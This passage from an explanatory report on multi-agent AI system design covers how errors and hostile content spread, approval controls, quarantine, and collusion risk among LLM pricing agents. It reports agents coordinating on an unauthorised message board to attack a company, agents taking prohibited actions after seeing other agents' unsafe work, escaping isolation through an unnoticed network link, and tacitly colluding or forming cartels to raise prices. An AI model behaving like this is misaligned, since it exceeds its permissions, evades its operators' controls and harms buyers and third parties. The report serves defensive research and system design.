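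Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to a higher-level agent that saw several answers to the same sub-task. A star network in which each worker does a different part lacks this protection, because the orchestrator has no second answer to compare with each worker's.

A linear team can also recover from a faulty agent if it has enough checks. In one three-agent coding team, a faulty coder cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. The researchers then told every agent to challenge the work it received and added an inspector to review and correct all messages. With both changes, the success rate rose to 75%.

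### Where to put the checks

The orchestrator's plan should usually be checked first, because a mistake in it can affect every worker. When Huang and colleagues made the product manager in a programming team faulty, the team succeeded on 22% of tasks, compared with 26.8% when they made the coder faulty. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced failures in four kinds of agent system and attributed most of them to the orchestrator and 32.4% to individual workers. A separate agent or a person should review the plan before the workers start, since an orchestrator may not notice that its own instructions are wrong.

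In a chain, checking early also saves work. If the first of five stages contains an error, catching it right away means redoing only that stage, while catching it at the end may mean redoing all five.

The checker should test the work directly instead of relying on the worker's description of it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, agents spotted a bug, then accepted the same faulty code once a comment said the bug had been fixed. Running the code would have exposed the problem. A test suite or a fresh look at the original source is also less likely to miss the same errors as the model. The checker must not gain from approving work, or it may collude with the workers.

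If several workers vote on each answer and the owner can check only some answers, those with close votes seem the obvious choice. They were the best choice in Krishnamaneni and Kurni's example. Checking the answers with the closest votes, about a quarter of the total, lowered the error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%, while checking the same number at random lowered it to 9.06%.

But when the faulty evidence misled each worker 90% of the time instead of 80%, checking close votes did worse than checking at random, leaving an error rate of 9.98% compared with 9.41%. Strongly misleading evidence produces large majorities for the wrong answer, so the best policy was to check unanimous votes first, which left an error rate of 6.73%.

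These results assume a verifier that is wrong only 2% of the time. In the 80% case, if the same faulty evidence always misleads the verifier too, checking every answer leaves an error rate of 11.8%, slightly higher than with no checking. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend sampling both cases with close votes and cases with one-sided votes, then using trusted answers to measure how often the majority and the verifier are wrong.

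Large teams can lose information when they combine votes in stages. If nine workers who make mistakes independently form three groups, and each group reports only its majority, the error rate rises from 1.96% to 3.02% because two groups split 2–1 can outvote a unanimous third. The groups can avoid this loss by reporting the number of votes on each side, and the orchestrator still receives only three messages.

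For more complicated teams, the owner can look for weak points by planting errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu et al., 2026) ran each question with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. It combined these measurements to predict how strongly an error would affect the final answer. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the team's structure.

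Yu and colleagues used a similar analysis to identify which agent needed help. Giving that agent relevant documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with using no documents, and used 16% more tokens. Some of the gain may have come from the documents themselves, regardless of which agent received them.

### How many agents to use

Adding workers increases the amount of coordination a team needs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a star took 27.7. Their fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Under a fixed computing budget, this leaves each agent less for its own work, which they consider a serious limit beyond three or four agents. However, the best number of agents varied. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while a star of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents gained less and less beyond five.

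An owner with a fixed budget should probably spend it on the workers' model before the orchestrator's. In mixed stars on the web-browsing benchmark, a strong model helped more in the workers' role than in the orchestrator's for all three developers' models. The advice to check the plan first still holds, because even a capable orchestrator can misunderstand the task.

Adding layers of managers risks losing what the workers find. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) studied records of research agents and found that when a search returned one result, the agent used it in its next turn only 57% of the time. The paper also estimated that about one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another goes off target. Together, these figures imply that each extra layer keeps only about 54% of the findings. The true loss is probably smaller, because agents are right to ignore irrelevant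 search results.

He argues that layers can still protect the final answer. The top agent's context lasts for the whole job, so an error that enters it stays there, while an error in a temporary worker's context may disappear with the worker. With more layers, the top agent reads fewer items and so has fewer chances to absorb an error. He weighs this benefit against the lost findings and calculates that two or three layers are best for typical research tasks.

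An extra agent may be more useful as a second checker than as another worker. In the five-worker example, a second checker that caught 75% of the remaining errors would lower the chance of a surviving error from 12% to 3%. If it tended to miss the same errors as the first checker and caught only 25% of those remaining, the chance would fall only to 9%.

### When one agent is better

A single agent is usually better than a team when each step depends on the one before, as in the Minecraft tasks, and may also be better when it already does well alone. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

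The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because it rests on six benchmarks. The equation's term for this effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. If the rule holds, single agents will be the better choice for more tasks as models improve. Estimates by He, from different data, suggest that 0.7% to 11.3% of agents' working sessions are worth delegating to other agents.

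The owner can find out whether a team is better than a single agent for its own work by giving one agent the same tasks and total budget as the team. Suppose a correct report is worth 50 units. A single agent gets 80% of reports right at a cost of 5 units per report, and a team gets 88% right at a cost of 20. The team's extra accuracy is worth 4 units per report but costs 15, so the single agent is better unless a correct report is worth more than about 188 units.

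The owner can also replace the team with a single agent and keep the separate checker. In the error-survival model, the chance that an error survives is 12% whether one agent does all five parts or five workers do them, as long as the same checker is used.

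## Limiting the spread of hostile content

Hostile content spreads through a team over the same links as honest mistakes, but an attacker can choose where to start, keep repeating a claim and word it to persuade. In the hypothetical translation market, ten checkers review every draft and share a file of notes. Suppose a draft contains the false claim that the platform has exempted a seller from review, and one checker believes it and adds it to the notes. The other nine checkers then read it there.

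Content can also spread between agents that nobody meant to connect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with separate tasks used an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and some of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent investigation that counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack.

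### The epidemic threshold

In each round of the standard epidemic model, an affected agent passes the claim to each neighbour with probability β, the transmission rate, and drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate. An agent that has dropped the claim can pick it up again.

The network affects the spread through one number, λ, the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix (a table with a 1 for every linked pair of agents and a 0 for all other pairs). λ measures how fast the number of possible routes grows with each extra step, including routes that double back. On a ring, every step can go two ways, so λ is 2. In a complete network of ten agents, every step can go nine ways, so λ is 9. In a star of ten agents, there are nine ways out of the hub but only one way back, so the number of routes grows ninefold every two steps. That averages to threefold per step, so λ is 3.

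The claim dies out if β × λ is less than δ. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives this condition in the form β/δ < 1/λ.

Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.25 for the ten checkers. While few checkers are affected, the number affected changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βλ per round.

| Network | λ | β × λ | Early change per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.2 | −5% | Dies out |
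| Star | 3 | 0.3 | +5% | Can persist |
| Complete | 9 | 0.9 | +65% | Can persist |

The shared file connects every checker to every other, so the claim spreads quickly. In a group this small, chance eventually ends any outbreak, but that can take a long time above the threshold.

A claim can still do damage below the threshold. A checker that couldn't pass the claim on would believe it for four rounds on average. On the ring, all the checkers could believe it for a combined total of up to 20 rounds.

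The threshold is the same if checkers remember a correction and never believe the claim again. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) showed that the network affects the threshold only through λ in all the standard epidemic models it examined, including those with lifelong immunity.

Hubs can raise λ even when most agents have few links. A star of 101 agents has an average degree just below 2, but its λ is 10, compared with 2 for a ring of the same size.

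### Where language-model agents differ

An operator can estimate the two rates by measuring how harmless content spreads. *From Spark to Fire* fitted a model of this kind to teams of five agents by tracking a random codeword over five rounds. But agents can't doubt a codeword as they can a false claim, so the two may spread differently.

The epidemic model also treats each contact as a separate chance of infection, whereas a language model reads its neighbours' messages together and can weigh them against one another. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model from sociology in which an agent's belief becomes, in each round, a weighted average of its starting view, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. This model closely matched experiments with several families of language models on star and complete networks.

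Suppose nine ordinary agents start with a belief of 0 in a false claim, and one attacker always holds a belief of 1. Each ordinary agent gives 20% weight to its starting belief and 80% to the average of its neighbours' beliefs. The model gives these results.

| Attacker's position | Average final belief of the other nine |
|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 |
| Anywhere in a complete network | 0.31 |
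| Anywhere on a ring | 0.22 |
| Outer agent of a star | 0.17 |

The complete network has three times the star's λ, but an attacker at the star's hub is much more effective because the outer agents hear only from the hub. If ordinary agents gave no weight to their starting views, the attacker would eventually convince everyone in all four cases. Stubborn agents are safer, but they find it harder to agree. Abedini and colleagues therefore recommend lowering an agent's trust only in neighbours that seem hostile.

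Cutting links can even help an attacker, because it also cuts agents off from honest ones. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word from two options. The agents followed response patterns taken from four language models. After the population had settled on one word, the researchers added agents that always used the other.

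With Phi-4, committed agents had to make up 12.8% of the population to overturn its preferred word when every agent had four neighbours, and 28.8% in a complete network. With Llama 3.1 the effect was reversed, with 30.7% needed when every agent had four neighbours and 23.7% in a complete network. The committed agents' position in the network had a more consistent effect. On a network with large hubs, the median share needed was 3% when they held the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links.

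How content reaches an agent also matters. Wu and colleagues tested agents in 20 scenarios and found that they took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% after exposure to another agent's unsafe work. Asking directly for the same harmful result was less effective. An operator that tests its agents only with direct requests could therefore underestimate β. Wu and colleagues measured a single step from one agent to the next, not a whole outbreak.

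### How much network structure matters

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) was an early comparison of network structures. Six GPT-4o-mini agents judged 153 factual statements while one of them argued for false answers. The table shows the accuracy of the five honest agents.

| Network | First answer, before any messages | Tenth answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% | 84.2% |
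| Complete | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Ring | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Tree | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Star | 95.0% | 66.8% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that highly connected networks are more vulnerable. Their results only partly support this, because the complete network did better than the ring and the tree, and did best of all the networks on mathematics questions. The paper's centrality scores also suggest that the attacker was at the end of the chain but at the centre of the star, so the chain may have done better partly because its attacker was poorly placed. The star's scores also imply that its outer agents were linked to one another.

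The kind of content made a large difference. When the attacker promoted social stereotypes instead of false facts, the honest agents still recognised the stereotypes at least 99.8% of the time in the last round. Safety training seems to protect agents from obviously objectionable content, but much less from plausible falsehoods.

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied leaks of private data. One agent held invented personal records, and another tried to obtain them while the whole group worked on a shared question. The study averaged its results over different agent positions, which makes its comparison of networks fairer. The table shows the share of private details that leaked in groups of six agents.

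| Network | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Ring | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

Changing the model from Llama to GPT-4o reduced leaks more than any change of network. Leaks also became less common with distance. On the Llama ring, 29.5% of the details leaked to an adjacent agent, 15.4% to an agent two links away and 6.1% to the agent opposite. Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds, so a defence that reacts later would miss them. Dates and places leaked far more often than names or official identity numbers.

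In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a different danger, a user who asks the system to do something harmful. They compared 13 designs in up to three settings each and found most of them more vulnerable than a single agent. The table shows how often GPT-4o systems completed the harmful task. Each team had four specialists.

| Design | Web browser | Writing code | Desktop |
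|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Complete | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No design was safest in every setting. In the browser setting alone, the rate ranged from 3% for a star whose orchestrator approved one step at a time to 38% for a star with two specialists. Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialists in a star see only small, innocent-looking parts of the task, while agents in the complete network see the whole request and can refuse it. The complete network was the least useful design in the browser, where it completed 81% of harmless tasks, compared with 92.9% for the single agent.

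Stronger safety training helped a great deal. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks, however the roles were divided. These experiments didn't include a hostile agent inside the team, so they don't show which design would best contain one.

### Who may speak, who may authorise and who may act

A false claim does the most damage when an agent acts on it. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate three permissions that a simple network diagram combines. Suppose one agent relays a message to another saying that someone has approved a $100 expense claim. The sender may have no right to approve expenses, and the receiver may be able to request a payment but not approve one. The payment tool can check for valid approvals before it releases money.

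Agents received invalid approvals in 48 simulated tasks. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 almost never did. The tool carried out none of these requests, which was certain in advance because it followed a fixed rule that no message could override.

The number of approvals required determines how many approvers an attacker has to control. Suppose each of three approvers has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. If the tool requires approval only from one particular approver, the chance that a false claim can get through is 10%. If it requires approval from any two of the three, the chance falls to 2.8%. But if all three run the same model, and any message that fools one fools them all, the chance stays at 10%. The tool checks who approved the claim but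 has no way to check whether the claim is true.

Proof of a sender's identity doesn't solve this problem. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, authenticated approvals made two models 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on false claims. The increase for true claims was about the same.

When the final wording stayed the same, the route a message took had no large effect in any of 27 comparisons. When agents along the way could rewrite the message, the results varied from model to model. An operator may therefore gain as much from restricting what an agent can change, approve or do as from removing links. For example, all ten checkers could keep writing notes, but the platform would pay a seller only after two checkers had separately submitted passing scores. A false exemption could still spread through the notes, but reading it wouldn't be enough to release a payment.

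These controls have a cost too. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead with only 0.8% of the legitimate actions.

### Containing an outbreak and what it costs

If the checkers need their notes, the platform can divide them into groups, each with its own file. It can also quarantine affected checkers by stopping them from sending anything until it has cleaned their memories. The table shows the share of affected checkers that the platform must find and quarantine each round for the claim to die out, assuming the same rates as before.

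| Arrangement of ten checkers | Links | λ | Share to quarantine each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 45 | 9 | 87% |
| Two complete groups of five, with one bridge | 21 | 4.24 | 23% |
| Star | 9 | 3 | 7% |
| Ring | 10 | 2 | None |
| Five separate pairs | 5 | 1 | None |

**Separating agents into small clusters**, which can also favour cooperation, can limit how many agents one attack reaches. It also slows the spread of useful information. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, populations based on the model QwQ took up to 12.2 times as long to agree when each agent had four neighbours as they did in a complete network, but at most 1.8 times as long when each had 16. A large platform can therefore remove most of its links without slowing agreement much.

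**Inspected bridges.** An inspector on the bridge between the two groups does little to stop an outbreak inside either one. *Effect of the Interconnected Network Structure on the Epidemic Threshold* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2013) gives a formula for networks joined by weaker links. If the inspector blocks 90% of hostile messages, λ falls only from 4.24 to 4.02. The inspector benefits the other group by delaying the claim's arrival. While the checker at one end of the bridge holds the claim, the average wait before it crosses rises from 10 rounds to 100.

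Inspectors also block harmless messages. Suppose 1,000 messages a day cross the bridge and two are hostile. An inspector that catches 90% of hostile messages and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will stop about two hostile messages and 50 harmless ones. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by limiting false alarms and letting an agent rewrite a blocked answer once before the system refuses it. Its detector cut successful attacks by 43% on one benchmark, with almost no loss of useful work. An existing detector did no better than chance on unfamiliar data until it was retrained, so an operator should train and test an inspector on its own traffic.

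**Limits on what a link carries.** The platform could replace free-text notes with fixed fields, such as the type of error and how often it occurs. Agents could then no longer pass on a false exemption, but they also couldn't pass on a useful warning that fits none of the fields. Narrow links can also keep agents from seeing evidence of harm, as may have happened with Hagag and colleagues' specialists. When the complete browser team shared its full history, its success on harmless tasks rose from 81% to 97.6%, while harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%. But on the desktop, sharing raised harmful completions from 13.6% to 18.2%.

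**Quarantine.** When a platform cuts off an agent by mistake, it loses the work that agent would have done. If it wrongly flags each checker in 2% of rounds and holds it for five rounds, it loses about 9% of the checkers' working time. Mistakes do more harm at a hub. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a detector that flagged the harmless centre of a star. Cutting the centre's outgoing links stopped it from passing anything on, and the other agents in a star have no other way to reach one another. A platform that depends on a hub should keep a replacement ready.

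Quarantine also fails if an agent has a link that the operator doesn't know about. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data through a network that both joined by default. Switching off network access closed that path and still let the agent run programs locally. However, it would also cut off web access for an agent that needs it for its work.

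## Estimating the risk that rival agents will collude

Rival sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut to start a price war, as in the earlier example of two translation sellers. Theory shows when the threat of a price war can have this effect, and experiments with pricing agents give some idea of how often it does.

### How patient sellers have to be

A seller's patience is its discount factor, δ. With a δ of 0.9, a profit of 10 tomorrow is worth 9 today. A seller that expects the market to close soon has a low δ, even if its owner is patient.

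Suppose n sellers offer the same service at the same cost. Every buyer chooses the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the buyers equally. If the sellers compete, the price falls to cost and none of them makes a profit. If they all charge the price that maximizes their combined profit, they make P per period in total, or P/n each.

A seller that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost P. From the next period on, the others charge only their cost, and it earns nothing. If it keeps the high price, it earns P/n now, δP/n in the next period, δ²P/n in the one after, and so on, which adds up to P/(n(1 − δ)). Keeping the price is at least as good as cutting it if this sum is at least P, which means:

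δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Sellers | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 24 | 0.96 |

With more sellers, each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain from taking the others' shares. This effect depends on the number of independent owners, since seven sellers with the same owner have no reason to undercut one another.

The condition assumes that any seller could serve the whole market, that the price war lasts forever and that nobody knows when the last period will be. It also assumes that rivals react in the next period. If they take k periods, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Five sellers with a δ of 0.95 can sustain high prices if rivals take four periods to react, but not if they take five.

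Sellers need less patience to keep colluding when a price cut wins fewer customers. Keppo, Li and colleagues give a formula for two sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025). The minimum δ is the one-off gain from cutting the price, divided by the profit from cutting minus the competitive profit. For the translation sellers, this is (7 − 6)/(7 − 4), or 1/3. If a rival notices only half of all price cuts, the minimum rises to 1/2.

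These conditions rarely rule out collusion on a platform where agents change prices every day. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's has a daily δ of about 0.9997, which is high enough for collusion among more than 3,000 sellers. But patient sellers can also settle on many other prices, including the competitive one, so an operator can't use these conditions to predict which price its agents will reach.

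### The dispute over learning algorithms

Much of the current research follows *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated sellers that used Q-learning. This method keeps a table with a value for each price in each situation, which could be defined by the previous period's prices, for example. After each period, the algorithm moves the value of the price it charged towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of its best option in the new situation. It usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes tries a random one.

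The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed and under several kinds of uncertainty.

Critics object that such results depend on details of the algorithm. Bichler and colleagues cite work in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they experimented enough. Other work found that the outcome depends on whether an algorithm learns only from the price it charged or also estimates what other prices would have earned. Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

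Some algorithms reach high prices without punishing rivals. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studied bandit algorithms, which choose between options using only their own past earnings. Each algorithm set either a high or a low price and had no information that a rival existed. When both sellers used the same kind of deterministic algorithm, they always ended up charging the high price.

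To see why, suppose the two translation sellers start together and follow identical rules, so they always change price on the same day. Each earns 6 when both charge the high price and 4 when both charge the low one, so neither learns that it would earn 7 by undercutting alone. Algorithms that keep experimenting at random fall out of step, and Douglas and colleagues proved that they never settle on the high price in the long run, though algorithms that gradually stop experimenting sometimes do.

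It is debatable whether this is collusion, since neither seller reacts to the other, but buyers pay the high price either way. Hiding rivals' prices may therefore not be enough to prevent high prices.

Wu and Zeevi (2026) are more optimistic in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. They model sellers that estimate demand from noisy sales data. Sellers that ignored their rivals' prices reached the competitive price if they kept experimenting at a steady rate. If they experimented too little, prices could settle anywhere from nearly competitive to nearly collusive. Sellers that took rivals' prices into account earned more than those that didn't, and when all sellers did this, the market became competitive. However, apart from their experiments, the sellers in this model always chose the price that maximised current revenue, so the threat of a later price war could not influence them.

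Another objection is that the algorithms take too long to train. In one set of Q-learning simulations, described below, sellers took about five million periods on average to settle. Products on Amazon reportedly changed price every ten minutes on average in 2018, and at that rate five million periods would take 95 years. Firms could train their algorithms in simulations first, but Bichler and colleagues cite research in which collusion broke down when the algorithms moved to a different market.

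### Sellers that use language models

Language models largely avoid the training problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent had a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit, was 1.92.

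Each run lasted 300 periods. The agents saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and their own sales and profits. They also wrote themselves notes for the next period. They didn't know the demand formula and couldn't send messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of colluding or punishing a rival.

The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Prices under the second averaged 1.69. An agent's owner could therefore raise prices for buyers with an instruction that sounds harmless.

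To find out why the agents set high prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Replacing the notes with advice to undercut lowered the price by almost the same amount, so the increase did not come simply from erasing the notes. The agents therefore set high prices partly to avoid a price war.

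The agents' actual punishments were mild. With the prompt that stressed profitability, an agent charged only about 0.01 less on average after its rival had charged 0.10 less. With the other prompt, the reaction was about a fifth as strong.

High prices also appeared when the two sellers had different prompts or products of different quality. When the researchers repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that stressed profitability, the average price was 1.79, 22% above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 is now about a year old, so an operator should repeat the test with the models its sellers use.

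The results vary between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the same two prompts. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the prompt that stressed profitability, but averaged slightly below it with the other prompt.

The risk extends to platforms where agents bid for jobs. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two bidders valued an item equally and the highest bid won. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. Bidders whose prompts included the reminder that lower bids mean lower payments each kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% when the reminder was that higher bids win more often. In a market for jobs, where the lowest bid wins, the same behaviour would make clients pay more.

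### When sellers differ or there are more of them

In the main experiments by Fish and colleagues, the two sellers were identical, which is unlikely on a real platform. Keppo and colleagues tested several differences between sellers in the same kind of market, using an open-weight DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The prompts gave patient agents a δ of 0.95 and short-sighted ones a δ of 0. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times, for up to 1,000 periods, and counted a market as settled once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods.

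| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Periods to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
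| One patient agent and a Q-learning seller that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | Never |

Where the market never settled, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the final period, so the typical price was higher.

**Unequal patience and data.** Both results fit the theory. A short-sighted seller doesn't care about a future price war, so the threat of one can't stop it from undercutting. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a price cut. In one run, the seller without this data kept its price at 1.60 while its rival settled at 1.55 and took some of its customers.

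When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. This seems to contradict the result on patience, but their instruction still asked for high profits over many periods, while a δ of 0 makes future profits worthless. The instruction also made the agents mention price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often. A vague instruction to prefer early profits is therefore weak evidence that an agent will compete.

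Using a smaller model for one seller didn't help buyers because it changed neither the seller's patience nor what it could see. It also gave the pair a leader. In one run, the larger model kept its price near 1.82 while the smaller one experimented. The smaller model eventually settled between 1.80 and 1.85, and the larger one then charged 1.75, low enough to win extra customers without starting a price war. Reaching a stable price took more than twice as long as with equal models, but with hourly price changes it would still take less than three weeks.

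**Different algorithms.** The patient agent tried to keep prices steady, but the Q-learning seller kept changing its price, and the agent eventually followed it to lower prices. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a mix of algorithms protects buyers. The evidence is limited because each Q-learning seller had trained against another Q-learning seller and then had at most 1,000 periods to adapt to a language model, far fewer than Q-learning usually needs.

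The table compares every price with the competitive price for two sellers, which overstates how much adding sellers protects against collusion. Under the researchers' demand formula, adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price.

| Patient agents | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Actual price | Above the competitive price | Share of the gap to the monopoly price |
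|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

The monopoly price rises with the number of sellers because each seller in this model adds a slightly different product. Buyers with more choice are less likely to leave without buying, so sellers that act together can charge more. The higher monopoly price accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.20 difference between the prices of two and three sellers. The rest arises because three sellers reached their monopoly price and two did not. One possible reason is that the monopoly price for three is exactly 2.00, a round number that agents could easily settle on without communicating.

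A δ of 0.95 satisfies the condition for up to 20 sellers, so lack of patience doesn't explain why prices were lower with four and five. Keppo and colleagues think the agents were less sure of what their rivals would do. The test for a settled market also gets stricter as sellers are added, because every pair has to stay within 5%.

Five sellers are therefore less likely to collude than three, but they still might. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms of unequal size chose how much to produce. In all three experiments, the four largest firms, with 95% of the market, produced less than the competitive amount, which kept the price high. The smallest produced more than the competitive amount, and every firm earned at least its competitive profit.

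Differences between sellers also protected buyers less when the agents used a stronger model. Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The markup was 36% with unequal patience and 42% with unequal data. Both kinds of difference lowered prices, but all three prices were above the monopoly price.

### Dividing customers among sellers

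Sellers can also avoid competing by leaving each other's customers alone. This takes no more patience than sharing every customer. If n sellers each control an equal share of the market, each earns P/n. A seller that starts selling in all the other areas earns P once, before the price war begins, so the minimum δ is again 1 − 1/n.

Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, found that algorithms can learn to divide customers without threats. Two Q-learning sellers offered the same product and set a separate price for each customer label, such as location. In the basic version, neither seller remembered its rival's past prices. With 2 to 16 groups of identical customers, one seller alone had the lowest price in more than 86% of the groups.

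Only some of these groups paid high prices. In 46% of cases with two groups and 12% of cases with 16 groups, a single seller had the lowest price and charged more than half of what customers were willing to pay.

The researchers measured collusion as the profit sellers earned above the competitive level, as a share of the possible monopoly profit. In this comparison, customers differed in how much they would pay.

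| Market | Share of monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| One market for all customers | 74% |
| 16 groups, with a separate algorithm for each | 61% |
| 16 groups, with one algorithm per seller for all of them | 26% |

The last result contradicts the usual theory of firms that meet in many markets. In that theory, meeting in more markets makes collusion easier or leaves it unchanged, because a firm that undercuts its rival in one market can face retaliation in all of them.

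Xu and colleagues explain the difference by how Q-learning updates its values. Each update includes both the profit from one customer and the value of the seller's best price for the next, so profits from the groups a seller controls raise the values of its prices elsewhere. The seller then has less reason to change those prices, even where it has lost the customers to its rival or earns little because of competition. A few profitable groups can therefore keep prices stable in many competitive ones. With at least four groups, collusion was generally strongest among the customers willing to pay most.

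When a platform splits its market into neighbourhoods, the effect on prices depends on which sellers can serve each one. If every seller can serve every neighbourhood, Q-learning sellers may charge less on average, but some neighbourhoods may still pay much more than others. An operator that looks only at the average price would miss these differences. Language-model agents can reason about retaliation, so the usual theory may describe them better than it describes Q-learning sellers, and the operator shouldn't count on lower prices with them.

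The risk of collusion is greater if each neighbourhood has its own sellers, because buyers have fewer rivals to choose from. The hypothetical translation market has 24 independent owners of sellers. If all of them compete for every job, they need a δ of at least 0.96 to sustain a high price. If the platform divides them into eight neighbourhoods of three, the minimum falls to 0.67. Three was also the number of agents that reached the full monopoly price in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. The platform could still divide its checkers into small groups to contain hostile content, as long as all the sellers can compete for every buyer.

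The operator should also look at who decides how to group customers. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, if each seller chose the number of groups that maximised its own profit, one used four groups and the other treated all customers alike. Of all the combinations tested, this was the worst for buyers.

### A checklist for the operator

Private messaging between rivals also raises the risk of collusion. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set minimum prices, although nobody had told them to collude.

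A shared prompt can also help sellers coordinate. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions that two sellers shared. After three rounds, the sellers' prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level, although total profit did not change significantly. The same pattern appeared in new markets. A software supplier that improves one pricing prompt for all its clients could have a similar effect.

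An operator can use these features to decide which parts of its market to test first, but no formula combines them into a probability of collusion.

| Feature | Higher risk | Lower risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owners competing for the same job | Two or three | Five or more, though prices may still be somewhat high | Patience condition; Keppo and colleagues |
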